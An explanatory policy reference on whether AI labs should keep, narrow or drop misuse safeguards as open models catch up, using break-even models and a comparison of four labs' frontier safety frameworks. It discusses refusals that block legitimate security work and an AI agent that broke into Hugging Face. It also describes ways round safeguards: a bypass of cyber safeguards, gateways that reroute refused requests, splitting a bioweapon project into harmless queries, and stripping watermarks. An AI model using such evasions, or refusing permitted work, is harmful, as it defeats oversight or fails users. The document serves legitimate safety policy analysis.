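Comparing each decision to the current situation is a problem because the current situation keeps getting worse. In a made-up example, existing tools lead to 100 serious incidents a year, and every developer accepts a release or a relaxed safeguard if it adds no more than 5% to the current level.

| Decision | Incidents a year afterwards | Increase over the previous level | Increase over the original 100 |
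|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 105 | 5% | 5% |
| 2nd | 110 | 5% | 10% |
| 5th | 128 | 5% | 28% |
| 10th | 163 | 5% | 63% |

All ten decisions pass the test, yet incidents rise by 63%. If the developers had compared incidents after each decision with the original 100, the second decision would have failed.

A defender of marginal reasoning can answer that the tenth developer did not cause the first nine increases and cannot undo them, so its refusal would prevent about eight incidents a year, not 63. That is correct, and a lab that ignores it will overestimate what its own restraint achieves. But it applies only to one developer's decision at one moment. If a whole industry follows the rule "no more than 5% above the current level", the total increase can reach any size, as long as each step is small enough. A lab that relies on the argument should at least publish the total increase since some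 fixed date alongside its own contribution.

Two companies already measure some dangerous capabilities against a fixed year, so a rival's new release cannot make a dangerous model count as harmless. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a High level of biological capability by how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. For novel biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) compares with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. These baselines only determine whether a model is dangerous enough to need strong safeguards. A company can still consider its current rivals when it decides how strong those safeguards must be.

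### Every developer has the same excuse

Suppose lab A starts letting its model build exploits because GLM-5.3 is free to download. Lab B can now cite both GLM-5.3 and lab A, and A's service is a much closer substitute for B's than an open model that needs 217 gigabytes of memory. Lab C then has a stronger case than B. Each lab that relaxes its safeguard makes premise 2 more accurate for the next one, so the labs partly create the situation they cite to justify relaxing.

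Many labs could reason this way. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and most such commitments are voluntary. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, observe that one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considered too dangerous to open. They want developers to base releases on demonstrated safety instead of precedent or commercial pressure.

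The best reply is that an excuse can be true even if every lab can use it. If labs A and C have both relaxed their safeguards, lab B's restraint may accomplish very little. Anthropic makes the related argument that if one company pauses development while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research. That is a serious concern about pausing, but it applies much less to a single filter, because a lab can refuse to build exploits for unknown customers and still train leading models.

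Conditional promises are better than either one lab holding back alone or all labs relaxing their safeguards. Anthropic, for example, promises that its most capable models will match its competitors' overall protection if it has strong evidence that all those competitors can make a good case that they have contained catastrophic risk. This gives competitors some assurance that restraint won't just lose them customers, but a single careless competitor releases Anthropic from this particular promise. Legislation avoids that problem where it applies, as with the European ban on tools for making non-consensual intimate images.

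### A large service adds reach

A popular app can cause far more harm than an obscure program with the same capability. Suppose a hosted service has 100 million users, and one in 10,000 of them, or 10,000 people, would misuse a capability if the lab removed the filter. If half of those people would never have installed another tool, removing the filter would create 5,000 new abusers, possibly more than the obscure program's total number of users. The surge of sexualised images from Grok suggests that this effect can be large.

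Supporters of the marginal-risk argument can accept all of this. They can rightly reply that marginal risk, properly measured, already includes harm from people who would not have gone elsewhere, so reach calls for more careful measurement rather than a different method. But labs can test capabilities much more easily than they can observe whether blocked users go elsewhere, so in practice they tend to compare test scores instead of harm.

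As a partial remedy, Zhang suggests that a lab specify which attacker it is worried about before running any tests. The profile covers technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. An open model might fully replace the API model for a gang that has rented servers and months to spend, but not at all for a beginner with a free evening. A lab that says "attackers can already do this" should therefore say which attackers. If the safeguard mainly stops beginners, the gang's abilities don't affect whether it still works.

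### Responsibility for one's own product

All the objections so far are based on the assumption that only total harm matters, which many people reject. In a 1973 example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, an older chemist offers to get George, who badly needs work, a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he declines, a keener chemist will take the job. If only the outcome matters, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning leaves out George's special relationship to his own actions.

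When a hosted image generator turns a photograph of a woman into a fake nude, the lab's own computers make the picture, possibly for a fee, from a request the lab could have screened. She therefore has a complaint against that lab in particular. A shop that sells alcohol to a child cannot defend itself by pointing to the shop next door, and it is a similarly poor defence for the lab to say that Stable Diffusion could have made the picture too.

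The reply is that potential victims mostly care about whether the harm happens. If a filter prevents no harm, the lab is burdening its customers to keep its own conscience clear. Responsibility also comes in degrees. A model that explains a software flaw to an apparent security tester who turns out to be a criminal contributes less directly to harm than a model that draws an abusive picture.

The responsibility objection is most persuasive when the model's output is itself the abuse and few people have a legitimate reason to request it. It then justifies keeping the filter even if displacement is close to 100%. The objection is much weaker for exploit-building, where the same output helps defenders and the harm depends on how someone uses it. Anthropic accepts some of this responsibility, since it promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they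 add little to the risk from other developers' models.

### Do refusals mainly burden legitimate users?

The opposing view is that when a free substitute exists, a refusal mostly hinders legitimate users and does little to stop criminals. Z.ai has come close to this view publicly, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too. In their joint framework, Z.ai and Concordia AI add that defenders who run open models on their own equipment can respond to attacks faster and depend less on a few closed providers (Tse and colleagues). They are arguing for open release and do not urge labs with hosted models to stop refusing, but their argument supports that conclusion too.

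Safeguards do burden legitimate users. Refusals kept SaferAI from finishing its cyber test of Claude Opus 4.7, which hindered people who were trying to make models safer, while a criminal could have switched to GLM-5.2.

However, legitimate users can also switch to the open model. If it is good and easy to use, a refusal barely inconveniences a security tester, much as a film translator turned away from Voice Engine could buy voice cloning elsewhere. If it is worse or hard to run, the refusal burdens the tester but also hinders attackers. The refusal burdens mainly legitimate users only if switching is harder for them than for criminals.

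When open-weight models offer the same capability, an API safeguard sometimes burdens legitimate users more than attackers. A hospital's security contractor may have to use approved suppliers, keep patient data off unvetted systems and explain every tool to an auditor, while a ransomware gang has no such rules. The case for relaxing a safeguard is therefore fairly strong for professional security work, but very weak for making fake nude images of strangers, which has hardly any legitimate users to burden.

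Even when a safeguard heavily burdens legitimate users, an AI lab can exempt trusted users instead of removing it for everyone. Anthropic, for example, exempts some trusted users from the classifiers that block dangerous biology and chemistry requests. Such exemptions can help an established laboratory or security firm, but they are less helpful to an independent researcher with no institution to vouch for them.

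### What four labs have written

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each publish a policy that covers only the most serious risks from their models. OpenAI, for example, counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The rules below would therefore not apply if a lab dropped its filter on nude images or cloned voices.

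The newest versions are OpenAI's from April 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* from April 2026, and Anthropic's from July 2026.

| Company | How competitors' models can affect its decisions | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It may lower the safeguards it requires in a risk area if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones | Confirm the facts rigorously; find no meaningful increase in overall risk; announce the change; stay more protective than the rival and share information to show it |
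| Anthropic | It may go ahead with a model partly because others already pose the same risk | Publish an analysis of competitors, benefits and its own advocacy; get approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the argument plays a major role |
| Google DeepMind | It considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them | None stated alongside this factor |
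| Meta | It compares each new model with similar ones, including other companies' | No stated right to lower safeguards in its account of deployment decisions |

OpenAI's conditions look the strictest, but one of them is easy to meet when the rival has published its weights. Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open model, so almost any filter on a hosted service is "more protective". In that case, almost the only real constraint is the condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, and OpenAI assesses that itself.

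OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce this publicly. Google DeepMind uses similar reasoning, and gives the example that its own release probably adds little risk if similarly capable models have few protections.

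Anthropic has made the largest change since 2025. In May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic had already warned in earlier versions that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

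The research organisation GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's policy change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* it prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep.

Some of Anthropic's commitments depend on what its competitors do, but it expects to maintain or improve its current protections against help with known biological and chemical weapons regardless. Under this plan, an open model that answers dangerous biology questions would not be a reason for Anthropic to weaken its classifiers. The policy's capability thresholds do not cover hacking, so it makes no equivalent promise about exploit-building, where open models have most visibly caught up.

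Meta's 2025 *Frontier AI Framework* set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model that only matched existing tools could hardly do that, so the marginal-risk argument was part of the definition. The new version, which Meta calls significantly more rigorous in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), sets them by whether a model would "substantially contribute". A model can contribute substantially to an attack even if another model could have done the same.

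Google DeepMind's position has changed less. In February 2025, it was already calling security a collective-action problem, because one company's measures lose much of their social value if others don't adopt them (Google DeepMind, 2025).

### Has a lab used such a clause?

OpenAI's clause drew criticism as soon as the company published it (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI promised to acknowledge any adjustment publicly, so any use of the clause should be easy to spot, and no acknowledgement seems to have appeared. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements, has no competitor clause and leaves the older framework in use.

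In its best-documented recent decision, OpenAI moved toward stricter safeguards. On 7 August 2026, after GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were released, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's framework, and a model that reaches it must have safeguards even during development.

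Anthropic has to publish a risk report every three to six months, so any reliance on marginal risk should appear there. Outsiders would find such reliance harder to notice at Google DeepMind, because its wording makes competitors' models one of several factors in an ordinary decision.

The lack of a public case of a lab relaxing a safeguard because of competition is only weak evidence that competition has no influence. A lab can nearly always find another reason, as OpenAI did when it allowed edits to real faces in 2022.

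## How can a lab judge whether a safeguard is worth its cost, and for how long?

A lab deciding whether to keep a safeguard has to compare the safeguard's cost with the harm it still prevents. The cost is easier to measure, and Anthropic has published part of the cost of its filters that block questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

### What safeguards cost

These filters are *classifiers*, separate models that check conversations for forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version. One classifier reads the user's request, and another scores the answer as the main model writes it and can cut it off midway. In automated tests, the protected system refused more than 95% of attempts to trick it, compared with 14% without the classifiers. It needed 23.7% more computing power and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic.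 Anthropic's summary of the work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, adds that this rise in refusals, equivalent to 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, was not statistically significant.

The second version needs much less extra computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that screens all traffic with a *probe*, a simple calculation on numbers the main model already produces while writing. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, which reads the request and answer together. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra computing. Testers spent roughly 1,700 hours attacking the system and found one serious weakness, but exploiting it did not work on every test question.

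The drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the new design's benefit. In the same paper, a system of the older type refused only 0.073% of real traffic, so most of the drop probably came from other changes, such as different thresholds. The computing savings are more impressive, although general engineering improvements account for some of them.

An average over all traffic also doesn't show which users are refused most. A refusal rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000. If biologists and chemists sent one request in 1,000 and received all the refusals, the system would refuse half of their requests. The real figure is surely much lower, but Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their separate classifiers did. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* describes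 developers and researchers who encountered false alarms. Complaints don't show how common false alarms are, so a lab should measure wrongful refusals separately for the professions most likely to trigger its filters.

Human review of flagged conversations is another expense, and neither classifier paper estimates its cost. For example, a hypothetical service that gets 10 million requests a day and flags 0.05% of them would have 5,000 flags to check each day. If one reviewer can check 100 a day, the lab would need 50 reviewers on duty every day.

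Vetting delays customers. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, security professionals can apply for models with fewer blocks. They must prove their identity, describe their work and confirm that they meet security requirements. Anthropic aims to respond within seven business days, and customers who use Mythos through another company's cloud wait about five more after approval. Their total wait can exceed two weeks, which is too slow for a company already under attack.

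Vetting doesn't remove every refusal either. According to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), security professionals complain that even after verification, the same request can get a full answer one day and a refusal the next. This seriously hinders their work, because they often have to reproduce a flaw to find out whether it is dangerous.

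Anthropic's programme also requires most customers to let Anthropic retain their data. This is a particular problem for researchers who look for unknown software flaws, which can be worth millions of dollars. Crowdfense, a company in that business, does this work on its own machines to keep the material under its control, InternetUA reports. Such a company might avoid a hosted model for its most sensitive work even if the model never refused a request.

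Some legitimate users switch to another model when a safeguard blocks their work. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, and the company's security team asked a leading US model to help investigate. The model's safeguards blocked the work. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reports that the team then used GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 log entries. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has an interest in telling this story, but the safeguards did hinder its investigation. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* (2026), an opinion article from Cisco's security researchers, says the switch delayed the response.

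Cisco Talos recommends that security teams record how often models refuse them, and describes a gateway that automatically sends refused requests to an unrestricted model. With this gateway, refusals hinder honest users very little. But an attacker can set one up too, and then nearly every refusal displaces the attacker's request to an unrestricted model.

### A simple break-even model

The following model is this reference's own, and all its numbers are invented. It estimates the harm a safeguard prevents each month:

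monthly benefit = *N* × *p* × *h* × (1 − *d*)

*N* is the number of attempts at misuse, *p* the share the safeguard blocks, *h* the average harm from a successful attempt, and *d* displacement. The safeguard is worth keeping while this benefit exceeds its monthly cost, *C*, which includes the burden on legitimate users.

Suppose people make 10,000 attempts a month, the safeguard blocks 90% of them, and each success would do $500 of harm. Before any displacement, the safeguard prevents 10,000 × 0.9 × $500 = $4.5 million of harm a month. If it costs $0.9 million a month, it breaks even at 80% displacement, when a fifth of the original benefit is left.

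How long displacement takes to reach 80% determines the safeguard's shelf life. Suppose an open equivalent appears after six months, and users then move to it quickly at first and more slowly later:

*d*(*t*) = *D* × (1 − e^(−(*t* − 6)/6)), for *t* of six months or more

Here *t* is the number of months since the lab introduced the safeguard, and *D* is the ceiling on displacement. The table compares ceilings of 95% and 70%.

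| Month | Displacement, 95% ceiling | Monthly benefit | Displacement, 70% ceiling | Monthly benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0% | $4.5 million | 0% | $4.5 million |
| 9 | 37% | $2.8 million | 28% | $3.3 million |
| 12 | 60% | $1.8 million | 44% | $2.5 million |
| 17 | 80% | $0.9 million | 59% | $1.9 million |
| 24 | 90% | $0.4 million | 67% | $1.5 million |

With the 95% ceiling, the safeguard's shelf life is about 17 months, almost three times the lag. With the 70% ceiling, the shelf life never ends, because the benefit never falls below $1.35 million. A lab that estimated the lag perfectly could therefore still badly misjudge the shelf life if it didn't know how many users would never switch.

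The general formula is:

shelf life = *L* + *s* × ln(*D* / (*D* − *d**))

*L* is the lag, *s* sets how slowly people switch (six months in the example), and *d** is the break-even displacement, 1 − *C*/(*N* × *p* × *h*). If *d** is at least as high as the ceiling, the safeguard doesn't expire. The formula applies only if the safeguard is worth its cost at the start.

Changing one input at a time gives an idea of which ones matter:

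- If the lag is four months instead of six, the shelf life falls from 17 months to 15.
- If the lab halves the cost, the shelf life rises to almost 24 months.
- If the lab gets the cost below $225,000 a month, the safeguard never expires, even with the 95% ceiling.
- If the harm per success is $100, the safeguard only just covers its cost before any displacement. If it is $5,000, the safeguard never expires.

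In this example, the cost and the harm per success matter more than the lag, which gets most of the attention because researchers can measure it. Making a classifier cheaper, as Anthropic did with its second version, can therefore extend a safeguard's useful life even though it doesn't slow the progress of open models.

### Removing a safeguard can attract new users

The formula counts only the people who try to misuse a service while the safeguard is in place. When a lab removes the safeguard, other people may start trying, as happened on a large scale with Grok. If attempts triple from 10,000 to 30,000 a month and the 20,000 new ones come from people who would not have used another tool, they add 20,000 × $500 = $10 million of harm a month. This figure does not depend on *d*, which measures displacement only among the people the safeguard used to block.

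Removing a safeguard can therefore attract new misusers as well as bring back the ones it blocked. Even if every blocked user has already found another tool, the saving of $0.9 million disappears once newcomers make 1,800 successful attempts a month, or 18% of the original number. A mass-market app could easily exceed that if the change attracts publicity, but a specialist API with a few hundred business customers probably would not.

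The model also adds up costs and benefits that fall on different people. The lab and its customers pay for the safeguard, but a woman shown in a fake nude is harmed if the lab removes it. She has no reason to accept a $500 value for her loss, or to accept that loss so that some customers get faster answers. For harms like this, break-even calculations are more useful for choosing the cheapest effective safeguard than for deciding whether victims deserve protection.

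### Unknown inputs and rare catastrophes

A lab can estimate *N* from its logs and *p* from tests that try to get past the safeguard, although both estimates miss attempts that nobody recognises as misuse. The harm per success is harder to estimate, and displacement is harder still. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that harms from AI-generated content such as scams and intimate images are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

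A range is better than a single guess for such inputs. If the harm per success in the example is between $100 and $5,000, and displacement is between 30% and 95%, the monthly benefit could be from $45,000 to $31.5 million. The cost of $0.9 million is well inside that range, so the lab can't decide from the model alone. But it can use the model to work out what to investigate next. If displacement were known to be 95%, for example, the safeguard would be worth keeping only if each success did at least $2,000 of harm.

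An average harm per attempt means very little for a catastrophe that has never happened. A lab can instead calculate how much the safeguard would have to reduce the risk to justify its cost. The example safeguard costs $10.8 million a year. If it protects against an event that would do $200 billion of damage, it breaks even by lowering the event's yearly probability by about one in 18,500. If open models have already removed 90% of the protection, the original reduction must have been at least one in 1,850 for the safeguard to still break even.

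These thresholds are easier to discuss than a claim that the risk is "unacceptable", but nobody has the data to distinguish a reduction of one in 2,000 from one in 200,000, so the decision depends on who the safeguard stops. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) argues that murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare because the long training that gives people dangerous skills also teaches them professional ethics. AI could give people the ability without the training. If this is right, a biology safeguard that experts can get around may still be valuable, because it stops people who never learned those ethics. The argument is plausible for biology, where practical training takes years, but weaker for hacking, which many people teach themselves.

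The burden of proof should depend on the kind of harm. When successful misuse is common and each case does limited harm, a lab should keep a costly safeguard only if it has some evidence that the safeguard still works. When a single success could be catastrophic, the lab should remove the safeguard only if it has good evidence that the people it worries about already have an adequate substitute. Keeping a biology filter a year too long wastes money and frustrates researchers, but the lab can reverse that mistake.

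### How different safeguards lose value

The break-even model fits refusals best, because they prevent harm only when the blocked user doesn't go elsewhere. Other safeguards lose value in different ways:

| Safeguard | When it loses value | What often remains | Main burden on honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Blocked users move to another tool | Friction for casual users | Wrongful refusals |
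| Restricted access | Open models match the restricted capability | Protection for whatever the hosted model does better | Delay and exclusion |
| Consent checks | People can clone voices or faces elsewhere, or fake the consent | A barrier to casual impersonation | Usually a minute or two |
| Monitoring and bans | Careful offenders leave | Detection of those who stay, and deterrence | Loss of privacy |
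| Provenance marks | More content comes from tools that don't add marks | Tracing of content that still carries a mark | Very little |

A lab can prolong restricted access by moving it to newer models, and it can lift restrictions on some uses before others. The newer version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers of access. The first covers defensive work such as analysing malware and responding to incidents. Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on a customer's own systems or a client's, and Specialized Access is the highest tier. If a downloaded model can already analyse malware well, vetting people for that task protects very little, so the lab should open the first tier before the others. It can keep vetting people for attacks that no open model can carry out.

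Restricted access can leave the victims of an attack without the best models for cybersecurity, and newer models don't fix this. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* objects that only a few hundred organisations have approval to use the best US models for this work, although nobody can predict whom attackers will target next. Letting individuals and small companies apply helps only if they do so before they need the model. An emergency route with a decision within hours would work better, although criminals would try to use it too.

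Consent checks can stay worthwhile for a long time because they take so little effort from customers. A fraudster can fake the spoken consent statement with an open voice model, and a very large share of the fraudsters a check blocks may switch to open models. But if the check takes each honest customer a minute, preventing even a few impersonations is probably enough to justify it.

Monitoring usually stays useful longer than refusals because it doesn't depend on judging each request correctly on its own. A scientist and someone planning a biological weapon can ask many of the same questions, and the second person can split a project into dozens of harmless-looking tasks, as Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* points out. A filter that checks one question at a time may have no grounds to refuse any of them, but an investigator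 who reads three months of an account's questions is much more likely to notice the project.

Monitoring is also useful when the misuse would be possible elsewhere. It can deter people who fear being identified, and it can produce evidence for the police. A lab that stops refusing a type of request but keeps its logs can see whether misuse rises afterwards. Honest users notice monitoring less than refusals because it doesn't interrupt their work.

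Monitoring loses value when the most careful offenders leave. Cisco Talos says that state-sponsored hackers whom providers had banned moved to models on their own machines, though it gives no figures. Refusals can hasten these departures by alerting a suspicious user, who then continues where nobody can see. For low-risk requests, a lab may therefore learn more by answering and watching than by refusing. It can't do that when the answer itself would be dangerous or abusive.

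Monitoring reduces users' privacy, and the loss grows with the amount of data a lab keeps. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) warns that overly broad tracking of AI models and their outputs could enable surveillance of legitimate research. A lab can limit the loss of privacy by keeping only flagged conversations for long periods and restricting which employees can read them.

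### Marks that identify AI content

A *provenance mark* identifies where a piece of content came from. It can be a watermark in an image or recording, or signed information attached to the file. Marks help platforms label AI content and help investigators trace it to a provider, which can then look up the account that made it. They don't stop anyone from making a fake, and they do little for a victim whose friends have already seen the fake.

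Bengio and colleagues report that people can remove, forge or degrade these marks with fairly simple editing. Users of open models can also often switch the marking off, so a smaller share of AI content carries a mark, and the absence of one is weaker evidence that the content isn't AI-generated.

Suppose half of the images a newspaper checks are AI-made and no genuine photograph carries a mark. If 90% of the AI images are marked, only about 9% of the unmarked images are AI-made. If only 30% are marked, that figure rises to 41%, and a journalist who assumes that an unmarked image is probably genuine, which was fairly safe at 9%, would often be misled. In both cases, a mark still shows that an image is AI-made unless the mark is forged, so marks remain useful for tracing AI images even when the lack of one is no longer good evidence that an image is real.

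### Duties that don't depend on displacement

Sometimes the law leaves the lab no choice. The European Union's ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent, or child abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the wording, which covers realistic images, video and audio of identifiable people. The ban applies to both selling and using such systems, and consent must be explicit and specific to that piece of content. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €700 million, enough to fund the safeguard in the earlier example for decades.

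Labs still have some choice of safeguards. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) mentions safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate ones. A provider could therefore replace an expensive filter with a cheaper one, but it would need to show that the new one is adequate. The details may still change, since the European Commission is accepting comments on its draft guidelines until 8 January 2027 (Techkoll, *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*, 2026).

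European law also requires providers to put machine-readable provenance marks on AI output, so a lab can't drop them there just because open models produce unmarked images. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. Jarovsky gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of turnover.

US federal law puts more of the duty on the people and websites that publish intimate images. The Take It Down Act makes publication a crime and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act doesn't require developers of image generators to filter their output, but it matters to a company like X, which both generated and displayed pictures. Some states go further. Arkansas, for example, lets its attorney general sue developers that lack reasonable safeguards. Federal law also requires providers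 to report child sexual abuse material that they become aware of, so a lab must keep reporting it even if offenders have other tools.

In England and Wales, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offence to create, or ask someone else to create, an intimate image of an adult without their consent. This law applies to users, while the British government's ban on nudification tools is aimed at suppliers. The Internet Watch Foundation says the government also plans to let designated authorities test whether AI models can produce sexual images of children. A hosted provider that dropped its filter could fail such a test even if open models failed it too.

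Governments can also intervene without a law about a specific filter. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls that stopped Anthropic from distributing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Forlini, it did so after reports that someone had bypassed Fable's cyber safeguards. A lab deciding whether to relax such a safeguard should count possible lost sales as a cost, even if its own analysis finds that attackers would gain nothing from the change.

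### A review procedure

A lab can use the model even if it doesn't know every input. The procedure proposed here has four steps, and the first is to check whether a law requires the safeguard. If one does, the lab can only ask whether another method would satisfy the law at a lower cost.

The second step is to find out whom the safeguard blocks. The lab can draw a random sample of refused requests and have reviewers label each sender as an honest user, a casual abuser, a determined abuser or unclear. It should sample more heavily from professions that often trigger the filter. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a public index that could be a useful comparison, because it combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers similar harmless ones. The index's first version doesn't cover non-consensual sexual images, and no test of refusals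 can measure what people do after a refusal.

The third step is to test the substitute under the conditions each group would face. To simulate a determined gang, the lab can give skilled testers a modified open model, rented hardware and several weeks. To simulate a teenager, it should give someone without technical skills an ordinary laptop and one evening. If the skilled testers succeed and the unskilled one fails, displacement will be high among gangs and probably low among teenagers, which is much more useful to know than a single benchmark score.

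Displacement is hard to measure, but a lab can gather some evidence of it. It can ask security professionals whose requests were refused what they did next. It can also compare visits to nudify sites or requests on public forums before and after it changes a filter. For requests with many honest uses, it could remove the refusal for a random half of its vetted customers, keep monitoring both halves, and compare the results. It should not run that experiment with intimate images, because the people in the pictures would bear the risk without having agreed to it.

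The lab should decide in advance what will trigger a new review. Otherwise it may look for evidence only when it already wants to drop a safeguard. These thresholds are illustrative:

| Measurement | Possible trigger | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the best open model on the blocked task | 80% of the hosted model's success rate | An open equivalent exists or soon will |
| Ease of using the open model | A website offers it without filters | Casual users may now switch |
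| Blocked attempts | A fall of one-third with no change to the filter | Users gave up, moved or learned to evade it |
| Wrongful refusals in one profession | More than 2% of its requests | The burden is too concentrated |
| Confirmed harm involving the lab's model | Any severe case, or a steady rise in smaller ones | The safeguard is weaker than tests suggested |

Reviews every six months would catch changes that these triggers miss, and the interval would roughly match the four to six months that open equivalents have often taken to appear. The record of confirmed harm may need the most work. Bengio and colleagues (2025) cite an analysis of 20 organisations, few of which systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes.

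Finally, the lab has to decide whether to keep, narrow, replace or drop the safeguard. It should keep a safeguard that passes the break-even test across most of the plausible range. If the safeguard fails, the lab should often try narrowing it before replacing or dropping it. Suppose that refusals of malware analysis account for $0.7 million of the example's $0.9 million monthly cost but only $0.45 million, or a tenth, of its benefit. Those refusals weren't worth their cost even before open models caught up. If the lab allows malware analysis, the rest of the safeguard prevents $4.05 million of harm a month for $0.2 million. Its break-even displacement rises from 80% to 95%, so it could stay worthwhile indefinitely.

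It makes sense for a lab to replace a safeguard when it still needs some protection but refusals mostly block honest users. For requests to build exploits, the lab could let vetted customers make them and monitor how they use the results. Dropping a safeguard is reasonable when the people it stops have an equally easy substitute and few newcomers are likely to appear. OpenAI's waiting list for DALL-E 2 was a good candidate for dropping, since it delayed everyone and the filters did almost everything it did better.

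A lab that drops a safeguard should do it in stages, keep its logs, and decide beforehand what would make it restore the safeguard. In the example, with displacement at 90%, the safeguard prevents $450,000 of harm a month and costs $900,000, so dropping it saves a net $450,000. Just 900 successful attempts a month by newcomers would cancel that saving, and the lab should then restore the safeguard.
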